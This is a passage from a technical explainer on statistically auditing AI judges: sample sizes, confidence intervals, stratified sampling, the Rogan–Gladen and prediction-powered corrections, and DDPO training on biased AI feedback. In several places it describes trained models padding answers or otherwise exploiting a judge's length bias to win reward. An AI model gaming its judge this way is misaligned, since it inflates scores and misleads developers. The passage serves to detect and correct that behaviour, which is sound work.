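| To find one case | An error on 1% of items, 95% chance | 299 |
| To measure a rate | About 10%, within 3 points | 385 |
| To measure a rate | About 10%, within 1 point | 3,458 |
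| To show a strong lean | 20% disagreement, split 75–25, 80% chance | 145 |
| To show a weak lean | 20% disagreement, split 60–40, 80% chance | 970 |

So 145 pairs can be enough to show that a judge favours long answers, although they would measure its error rate only roughly. A more accurate judge needs a bigger audit because it produces fewer disagreements. If it disagreed with the experts on 5% of pairs, detecting a 60–40 split among the disagreements would take nearly 3,900 pairs. These figures assume that the experts choose the longer answer about half the time. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare error rates in the two groups of pairs, as before, and calculate the required size of each group separately.

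### Small samples and misleading intervals

Many audits have fewer than 100 labels, and at that size the usual confidence intervals are often wrong. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested the common methods by simulation and put the ones that worked into a Python package, evalstats. The main measure was coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

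For pass/fail data, Arawjo set true pass rates from 2% to 98%, drew 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size, and computed each type of interval on every sample. The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach first, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that a standard test wouldn't reject given the data.

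| Sample size | Wald | Bootstrap (percentile) | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

With 30 labels, a nominal 95% Wald interval missed the true rate about one time in five. Most of these misses occur when errors are rare. With a true error rate of 2% and 15 checks, 74% of samples contain no error, and in each of these the Wald interval has zero width. In the worst combination, the Wald interval's coverage was 16.6%, while Wilson's never fell below 90.8%. The averages in the table depend on how many extreme rates the simulation included. When Arawjo drew samples from real benchmark results instead, Wald coverage was higher, at 84.9% with 15 items and 94.9% with 100.

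Wilson's interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If the experts find 3 errors in 30 items, the Wald interval for the error rate is −0.7% to 20.7%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval is 3.5% to 25.6%. It is more trustworthy but still too wide to distinguish an excellent judge from a poor one.

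The interval for a lean has the same problem. To measure how much more often the judge picks the longer answer than the experts do, an auditor compares two verdicts on each item, so the data are paired. On simulated paired data, the bootstrap interval covered the true difference 76.4% of the time with 30 items and 88.6% with 100. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts before computing the difference. Its coverage at those sizes was 98.3% and 96.7%, so it is conservative.

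Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison, and evalstats does not report results with fewer than 15. These minimums are for using human labels to correct a judge's average scores, not for finding rare errors. Thirty random checks have only a 26% chance of including an error that occurs on 1% of items. Even if the judge agrees with the experts on all 30, its error rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three.

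### When the bias sits in a small part of the work

So far the error could have been anywhere. Now suppose that a judge errs on 10% of items in general but on 50% of legal questions, which make up 2% of its work. Its overall error rate is

$$0.98 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 10.8\%$$

An auditor who checks 500 random items will see a rate of around 10.8%, compared with 10% for a judge without the legal problem. The standard error at a rate of 10% and $n=500$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/500}$, or 1.3 points, so the 0.8-point rise is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 11,300 items, even if the auditor already knew that the normal rate was exactly 10%. The auditor would then see that the rate was slightly high, but not why.

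A sample of 100 legal questions is enough to show that the judge makes more errors on them than on other questions. The auditor would find about 50 errors, compared with the 10, give or take 3, expected if the judge were no worse on legal questions. Twenty questions would usually be enough. An audit of that size would find six or more errors 98 times in 100 if the error rate were 50%, but only about once in 90 if it were 10%.

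Some evidence suggests that language models' errors cluster like this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models on problem templates with varying parameters and found failures concentrated on particular values. Taking a majority vote over 4, 8 or 16 answers increased the concentration, because it removed the inconsistent failures and left the systematic ones. However, the models were solving problems rather than judging answers.

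### Stratified sampling and reweighting

An auditor rarely knows in advance that legal questions are the problem, but stratified sampling can check several possible problem areas at once. The auditor divides the judge's work into non-overlapping groups (strata), draws a fixed number of items at random from each, and looks at each group separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why a judge's accuracy may differ between groups with a judge that might be good at marking answers to "What is the capital of France?" and much worse at marking answers about the best way to cook a hamburger.

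If the auditor takes 400 ordinary items and 100 legal ones, legal questions make up 20% of the sample instead of 2%. The raw error rate would be about (40 + 50)/500 = 18%, which is far too high for the judge's work as a whole. Reweighting fixes this by giving each stratum its true share $w_k$ of the work:

$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

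Here $\hat p_k$ is the observed error rate in stratum $k$ and $n_k$ the number of items from it. The estimate comes back to 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 50% = 10.8%. Its standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 1.4 for 500 items drawn from the whole, so the auditor can examine the legal questions closely with little loss of overall precision. The shares have to be accurate, so the auditor should calculate them from the judge's full workload. Fisch and colleagues treat them as known because counting items by type needs no expert labels.

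Fisch and colleagues divide labels between strata to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. For a simple error rate estimated from expert labels alone, the standard rule gives each stratum labels in proportion to $w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. In the example, legal questions would get 16 of the 500 labels. That is sensible for measuring the overall rate, since errors in 2% of the work have little effect on it, but it is a poor choice for finding a locked-in bias. A model trained on biased legal verdicts will learn the wrong lesson about law however rarely the subject comes up. An auditor looking for bias should therefore set a minimum number of labels for every stratum, however small.

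### The cost of testing many features

Dividing the work into more strata, or sorting disagreements by more features, makes a false alarm more likely. By the same detection formula, 20 independent tests of an unbiased judge at the 5% level have a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's correction removes most of this risk, but each test then needs stronger evidence, so the audit must be larger.

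The number of labels needed grows much more slowly than the number of features tested. For the 75–25 split with 20% disagreement, an audit needs 145 pairs to test one feature, 282 to test 20 and 355 to test 100. This holds as long as every pair can be used to test every feature. Length and tone meet this condition because any pair of answers can be sorted by them. Subject does not, because the auditor can't use labels on legal questions to test for bias on medical ones, so each extra subject needs its own labels.

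Suppose the auditor spends the same 500 labels as before on 25 subjects, 20 labels each, and flags any subject with seven or more errors. If the judge errs on 10% of items in every subject, the chance of flagging at least one subject is about 6%. If legal questions are one of the 25 subjects and the judge errs on half of them, the audit flags them 94% of the time. A random audit of the same size would contain about 10 legal questions, with about 5 errors. That result would be significant if the auditor had chosen to test legal questions in advance (p = 0.16%), but not after correcting for 50 possible subjects.

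Auditors can detect slightly more real differences by using a less conservative correction than Bonferroni's. Arawjo compared eleven approaches by how often they showed that the best of several systems beat all the others. On pass/fail data, Bonferroni's correction did so 21.0% of the time, and Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, did so 21.9% of the time. The best methods that still controlled the chance of any false alarm reached 22.8%.

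Sample size makes a much bigger difference. Using real data, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets, which makes 28 pairs. With 20 tickets, the highest-scoring prompt was suboptimal 43% of the time. After correcting for the 28 comparisons, Arawjo could rule out the worst prompt in 3% of draws of 20 tickets and 97% of draws of 80.

### Auditing only the suspicious items

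Sending the experts only the items that look doubtful, such as the answers the judge rejected, saves labels but introduces verification bias into the audit. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often order the definitive test only for patients whose quick test came back positive.

Take a judge that has marked 1,000 answers, 800 of them good and 200 bad:

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
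| Judge accepts | 760 | 80 |
| Judge rejects | 40 | 120 |

The judge accepts 95% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 60% of bad ones (its specificity). It is lenient, wrongly accepting twice as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

Now suppose the experts review all 160 rejections but only a random tenth of the 840 acceptances. Those sampled acceptances would typically include 76 good answers and 8 bad ones. In the full set of reviewed items, the judge accepts 76 of 116 good answers (66%) and rejects 120 of 128 bad ones (94%). The experts see 40 wrong rejections and only 8 wrong acceptances, so the lenient judge looks harsh. A developer who trusted this audit would make the judge even more lenient.

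Because the auditor sampled the accepted items at random and knows the fraction sampled, reweighting can correct the estimate. Each accepted item reviewed counts ten times, so the 8 wrong acceptances become 80. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 8 cases, and its 95% interval is very roughly 30 to 130. Reweighting cannot correct the estimate if the experts review no accepted answers.

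Sending experts only the items on which two AI judges disagree is worse for finding locked-in bias, because it excludes every error the judges share. Even Kohli's nine judges shared 51 errors.

Arawjo simulated auditors who label suspicious or borderline items instead of a random sample, then ran tests that use the labels to correct the judge's scores. For the Friedman test, which compares several systems by rank, this selective labeling raised the average false-alarm rate only from 5.1% to 6.1%, but in the worst scenario it raised the rate from 12% to 59%. An auditor usually can't tell which scenario applies.

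Suspicious items are still worth reading because they can suggest which features or subjects to test. The auditor should keep them separate from the random sample and leave them out of the error rates. If the budget covers labels for only suspicious items or only random ones, it is safer to label random items from every stratum, and these must include answers that the judge accepted with high confidence.

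## Correcting scores and training data with audited labels

Expert labels on a random sample of answers show how often an AI judge errs. A developer can use those error rates to correct the judge's average score on thousands of answers that no expert has read and, with more work, to correct the training data. But the corrected score can be less precise than one computed from the expert labels alone, and it can be badly wrong if the labeled answers came from a different model than the one being scored.

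### From the raw score to the true accuracy

Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as good or bad, and let $\theta$ be the share that really are good. A judge with sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ accepts a share $q_1$ of the good answers and, wrongly, a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones. The raw score is the share of all answers that the judge accepts:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

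*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers ($q_1=0.9$) and rejects 70% of bad ones ($q_0=0.7$). If half the answers are good, the judge rightly accepts 45% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 15%, so the raw score is 60%. The same judge underrates very good models, giving a raw score of 84% when 90% of the answers are good. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true accuracy of 75%.

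Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%, as it should be.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. J is also the factor by which the judge shrinks differences in true score. If J is 0.6, a model whose true score rises from 50% to 60% gains only 6 points of raw score, and the correction divides by 0.6 to recover the full 10.

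Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 marked answers and 200 audited ones. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of $\theta$ where the errors canceled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The experts' labels define the true accuracy, so the correction does not remove any bias the experts share with the judge.

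### When the correction is worse than no judge

An auditor has only estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$, and dividing by J magnifies their errors. If the judge has marked $n$ answers and the experts have labelled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{J^2}$$

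The judge's verdicts are easy to collect, so $n$ can be very large, which makes the first term close to zero. With 100 good and 100 bad audited answers, the rest comes to (0.000525 + 0.000225)/0.36, or about 0.0021. The standard error is the square root of that, 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is plus or minus 8.9 points.

That is a poor result for 200 expert labels. If the experts had labelled 200 random answers and the developer had reported the share they accepted, without using a judge, the interval would have been plus or minus 6.9 points.

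Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than one based on expert labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the model being scored is right half the time, J has to be above 0.71, so the judge must be right on more than 85% of both good and bad answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

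The Rogan–Gladen formula does badly here because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the audited answers are a random sample, the labels also provide a direct estimate that about half of the answers are good, which the formula doesn't use.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information. It starts from $\theta_a$, the share of audited answers that the experts accept, and then uses the judge to check whether the audited answers were typical:

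$$\hat\theta = \theta_a + \lambda\,(p - p_a)$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of the audited answers that the judge accepts, $p$ is the share it accepts overall, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the difference between them. Suppose the experts accept 55% of the audited answers, while the judge accepts 64% of them and 60% of answers overall. The audited answers were apparently a little better than usual, so the 55% is probably too high. Basic PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1 and lowers the estimate to 51%. The tuned version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. For the judge in the example, that weight is 0.625, which gives an estimate of 52.5%.

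This correction works even if the judge is very biased. A judge that accepts far too many answers does so both overall and in the audit sample, so the leniency cancels out in $p - p_a$.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is the same formula with $\lambda = 1/J$. That makes it easy to compare the methods. For the example judge, 200 random labels and a true accuracy of 50%, the figures are:

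| Method | Weight λ | 95% interval | Labels needed for ±6.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±8.9 points | 333 |
| Expert labels alone | 0 | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| PPI | 1 | ±6.0 points | 152 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | ±5.5 points | 125 |

The Rogan–Gladen weight is so large that the estimate overreacts to chance differences between the audit sample and the rest.

### How many labels a judge can save

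Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for planning an audit. If the judge has marked many more answers than the experts, PPI++ reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. For yes/no verdicts,

$$R^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{p(1-p)}$$

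In the example, the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of 0.25 × 0.36/0.24 = 0.375, so 125 labels with the judge give the same precision as 200 without it. The same reduction applies to the number of labels needed for a given statistical power. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model's accuracy differs from 50% by 10 points, a developer needs about 196 expert labels without the judge and about 123 with it.

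The saving also depends on how often the model being judged gives good answers. A judge that is right on 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones saves 64% of the labels if half the answers are good, but only 39% if nine in ten are good.

A stricter limit applies when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, as is usual with the newest models. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, cite a 2025 paper by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt whose title, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", gives the limit. A simple version follows from the $R^2$ rule. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are bad, and a judge gets 100 of its 1,000 verdicts on them wrong. The most useful such judge rejects every bad answer and also 100 good ones, so only half of its rejections are right, and $R^2$ is 0.44. If its errors are split evenly between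 wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, $R^2$ is only 0.20. If it wrongly accepts all 100 bad answers, it accepts everything and saves no labels.

When the model and judge both have an error rate of $e$, the best possible $R^2$ is $(1-2e)/(2(1-e))$, which stays below one half however small $e$ is. Chen and colleagues note that PPI++ is already the most efficient unbiased method for yes/no verdicts in large samples, so a different unbiased correction will not overcome this limit. Such a judge can at best make 100 expert labels worth a little less than 200.

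Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested PPI on six sets of human-scored machine translations. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translations as the labelled sample and 800 more as the unlabelled one, and estimated how much better one translation system was than another. The 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The PPI intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based only on the human scores.

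Gao, Sicilia and Shi also found that the usual significance test with PPI can give too many false alarms when samples are small, partly because it has to estimate the variances from only a few labels. They suggest a permutation test instead, which compares the result with what random sign changes in the data would produce. When they scored two systems on different inputs instead of the same ones, the estimates became less precise in nearly every case, and the variance more than doubled on some datasets.

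### Reusing one audit for another model

PPI requires expert labels for answers from the model being evaluated, so evaluating ten models, or ten checkpoints of one model, requires ten audits. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to avoid this because $q_1$ and $q_0$ describe the judge. A developer could measure them once and apply them to every model.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues argue that the main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it stays unbiased when the share of good answers differs between the audit and the test. Suppose the developer audited a model with 50% accuracy and the next model's true accuracy is 70%. The example judge gives the new model a raw score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 70%, the true accuracy. Basic PPI with the old audit subtracts the old 10-point gap between judge and experts and gives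 62%. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen was the only method they compared that stayed unbiased when the share of good answers changed.

The argument depends on the assumption that the judge accepts the same share of good answers and rejects the same share of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. Fiedler's study examines what happens when this assumption fails.

Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer's reasoning without the final letter and judged whether the reasoning led to the right option. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for the audit and the rest for the test. For the reused audit, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might do with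 existing labels for an older model. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models.

The gaps in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Reused audit | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
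| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimate based on the reused audit put it 33 points behind, and the entire 95% interval (−49 to −19) was on the wrong side of zero.

The algebra explains why. If both models share the same $q_1$ and $q_0$, the $q_0$ terms cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, and the corrected gap is just the raw gap divided by J:

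$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

The correction divides the raw gap by a positive number, so it can't change the gap's sign. The raw gap was negative because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Dividing that gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 made the estimate worse, moving it from 17.5 points below the true gap to 37.8 points below it.

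Some of the apparent judge error may come from the set-up. The judges had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key covered only the final letter. If Gemma 3 often chose the right letter after insufficient reasoning, a judge that followed its instructions would have rejected those correct answers. But the statistical problem is the same whenever a judge consistently rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants to measure.

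Auditing each model separately removed the confident wrong answer but did not produce a useful estimate. Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates put the biology gap at −0.2 points under Mistral Large, with an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Because the judge's J on Gemma 3 is only 0.09, PPI++ gives its verdicts on that model a weight of less than 0.1. The resulting estimate is close to Gemma 3's accuracy on the audited questions, which was probably higher by chance than its accuracy on the full set.

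### What J can and cannot warn about

Fiedler recommends that developers report J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before they trust any corrected comparison. In biology both figures were clear warnings, with J close to zero for Gemma 3 and the 95% intervals for the difference well away from zero. In maths neither figure was a clear warning, since J was moderate and both intervals for the difference included zero, but the reused audit still showed a significant gap between two models that were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats the two figures as warning signs and not as a test that a comparison can pass.

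The difference in J can also miss leniency toward one model. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of model B's good answers and rejects 70% of its bad ones, but is more lenient with model A, accepting 95% of its good answers and rejecting only 65% of its bad ones. J is 0.6 for both models, so the difference is zero. But if half of A's answers are good, its raw score is 65%, and correcting that score with B's error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.65 − 0.30)/0.60 = 58%, which is 8 points too high.

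Something like this seems to have happened in Fiedler's additional tests on engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma 3's bad answers and 80% of Qwen's, but accepted a slightly larger share of Gemma 3's good ones. These differences partly offset each other in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. With the reused audit, Gemma 3 appeared to lead by 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and Fiedler also advises reporting both.

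So Fiedler disagrees with Lee, Zeng and colleagues less about the mathematics than about how often the assumption holds. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could break the assumption, and suggest separate error rates for short and long answers, just as stratified sampling separates subjects. This helps with features the auditor has thought of.

AI feedback gives a particular reason to side with Fiedler, because each round of training changes the very features of the model's answers that the judge responds to. Suppose the example judge overrates padded answers, and the trained model learns to pad. The judge used to reject 70% of the model's bad answers and now rejects 50%. If true accuracy stays at 50%, the raw score rises from 60% to 70%. Correcting the new score with the old audit's error rates gives (0.70 − 0.30)/0.60 = 67%, so the developer sees a 17-point improvement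 even though accuracy hasn't changed. The same problem could arise when a developer takes error rates from questions with known answers and applies them to questions without known answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues are right that a change in accuracy alone does no harm. But to check that nothing else changed, a developer needs experts to label some of the new model's answers. With those labels, PPI++ is usually the better method even if only accuracy changed.

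### Correcting the training loss

Training depends on which answers are good, but a corrected average shows only how many are. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the idea behind PPI to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Its main method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), modifies DPO, which needs no reward model.

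For each pair, DPO compares the model being trained, $\pi$, with a fixed copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right]$$

The number $m$ is positive if training has made answer $y_1$ more likely relative to $y_2$. The constant $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If the label marks $y_1$ as better, the loss is $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and it falls as $m$ increases. If the label marks $y_2$ as better, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-m)$, which falls as $m$ decreases.

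DDPO needs a large set of $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with human labels. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the average DPO loss on the large set using the AI labels.
2. Have the judge label the human-labelled pairs as well.
3. On each of those pairs, compute the loss twice, once with the judge's label and once with the human's, and take the difference.
4. Multiply each difference by a weight $w$, explained below, and average the results. This estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss.
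5. Subtract the estimate from the loss in step 1 and train on what remains.

In one formula,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

When judge and human agree, the difference is zero, so all of the correction comes from disagreements. When the judge prefers $y_1$ and the human prefers $y_2$, the difference is $-m$, and subtracting it adds $wm/n$ to the loss. Training then pushes $m$ down, toward the human's choice. If the judge usually picks the longer answer in pairs where the two disagree, the correction usually pushes toward the shorter one, without anyone having to identify length as the problem first.

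One weakness is that $m$ has no lower limit, so a large model that memorises the few disagreements can keep lowering the loss without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming bounded rewards, and in their experiments they trained for only two or three passes over the data.

### What the tests of DDPO show

In the main tests, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in preference datasets to imitate a bad judge, then restored the correct label for a random 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels and with ordinary DPO on entirely correct labels. In a further test, which used a real model's errors, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels and the larger Qwen3-30B supplied the "human" labels, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows how often each trained model won against the starting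 model's text for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO recovered most of the loss in the first three tests and about 60% of it in the last. However, the first three tests used random flips, which favour no kind of answer, so they provide little evidence about a judge that always favours longer or more confident answers. The errors in the last test may well have favoured some kind of answer, but Qwen3-30B both supplied the trusted labels and judged the final comparison, so any bias it had would have counted as correct in both places.

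The comparison also lacks a model trained by DPO on the trusted 20% of labels alone. A judge with 40% of its labels flipped is right 60% of the time, so its J is 0.2 and its $R^2$ is about 0.04. By Chen and colleagues' rule, such a judge would save only about 4% of the human labels needed to estimate an average. Training is a different problem, but it's quite possible that nearly all of DDPO's success came from the human labels. A better judge would be a fairer test. Xia and colleagues' error bound also suggests that a better judge would help more, since the number of human labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the rate at which the judge and humans disagree.

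Xia and colleagues propose a second method, DIPO, which directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers and doesn't assume that each answer has a single underlying quality score. DIPO beat its uncorrected version in every test, but on summaries with flipped labels it won 71.7% of comparisons, while a simpler method without the correction won 73.1%.

### Human labels for the right kind of answer

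The weight $w$ in DDPO corrects for a mismatch between the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs. The human-labelled answers may come from an older dataset written by other models, while the AI labels are for the current model's answers. For each human-labelled pair, $w$ is the probability that the current model would have written those two answers, divided by the probability that the original source would have. If padded answers make up 10% of the current model's output and 1% of the older dataset, each padded answer multiplies the weight by ten, so a pair of padded answers counts a hundred times. Because padded answers are rare in the older dataset, the correction for padding then depends on only a few human labels.

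Reweighting the older dataset cannot help if it contains no padded answers to weight. Xia and colleagues assume in their proofs that the source of the human-labelled answers has a reasonable chance of producing any answer the current model produces. This is hard to satisfy for long answers, even when the two sources are similar, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for all its words, so small differences multiply into very large ones.

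The label-flipping tests did not test the weighting, because the human-labelled pairs were a random fifth of the training pairs and so every weight was 1. In AI feedback, the mismatch between labelled and unlabelled answers is likely to be largest for the answers that matter most, because a model that has learned to exploit its judge writes kinds of answers that no expert has yet labelled. The most reliable remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the current model's answers, which makes the weights unnecessary.

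## Testing the judge on tasks with checkable answers

For checkable tasks, the trusted verdict comes from a test, a proof checker or an answer key instead of an expert. These verdicts cost almost nothing, so an auditor can collect thousands of them for every new version of the trained model. They also don't depend on whether an expert likes long or confident answers.

### How the test works

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ran such a test on 11 judges, using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks:

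1. The judge and seven other models answered every question.
2. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong with the answer key or, for code, by running tests.
3. The judge saw a question with its own answer and another model's, without the key or the authors' names, and picked the better one or declared a tie. It saw every pair in both orders, and opposite picks counted as a tie.
4. The researchers compared the verdicts with the key on the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

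The test left out pairs with two right answers because a preference between them may rest on style, and the answer key can't show whether that preference is mistaken. The judge must not see the key, since it would then only have to check whether two strings match, which is much easier than its real job of judging without a key.

Judges did better on tasks that they could solve themselves. The correlation between a model's accuracy at answering and at judging was 0.71 for the multiple-choice questions, 0.80 for maths and 0.90 for code. So the auditor needs tasks that are hard for the judge, because if it makes no mistakes, as on easy arithmetic, the auditor can't measure the direction of its bias.

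### Crossing correctness with length

Like an agreement rate, an accuracy figure doesn't reveal a bias. Counting how often the judge picks the longer answer doesn't settle the matter either, because longer answers may really be better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the judge's comparisons can't separate the two explanations, however many of them the auditor collects. In a standard model of paired comparisons (leaving out position bias), the chance that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

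$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and $c$ is the judge's bonus for length. If a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, the sum inside the brackets must be 1, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The long answer may be better by 1 with no bonus, or equally good with a bonus of 1, or anything in between. Across a whole dataset, raising the quality of every long answer by some amount and lowering $c$ by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$.

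Developers who correct for length using comparisons alone therefore assume that length and quality are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the correction helped where this assumption was roughly true and did harm where longer answers tended to be better.

A key solves the problem because it fixes which answers are right without the judge. The auditor takes some right and some wrong answers and prepares each in a short and a long version, so that length no longer goes together with correctness. Suppose the judge then marks 100 answers of each kind. These numbers are invented:

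| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 accepted | 92 accepted |
| Wrong answers | 20 accepted | 44 accepted |

The judge accepts far more correct answers than wrong ones at either length, but it also has a length bias. Lengthening an answer without changing its content raises the acceptance rate by 12 points for correct answers and 24 points for wrong ones.

The bigger rise for wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is more biased about them. A fixed bonus changes acceptance rates more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Measured in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the rise is about 1.1 in both rows, so a single value of $c$ fits both. But the percentages matter for training, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can raise its chance of a reward from 20% to 44% by padding a wrong one.

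Since each long answer is a rewrite of a short one, McNemar's test applies to each row. If the judge accepts 28 wrong answers only in their long version and 4 only in their short version, $z$ is $(28-4)/\sqrt{32}$, or 4.2. The test is safer here than in an audit with experts, because lengthening an answer doesn't change whether it is correct.

An LLM can write the long versions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for adding relevant but redundant sentences without introducing new information or changing the style. The auditor should check the long versions against the answer key too, because a rewrite can add or remove a mistake.

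The effect of padding on a judge's choice depends on the kind of padding. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it always chose the one with added clauses that sounded authoritative but carried no information. Obvious filler counted against an answer, so an auditor who tested only filler would have concluded that longer answers had no advantage.

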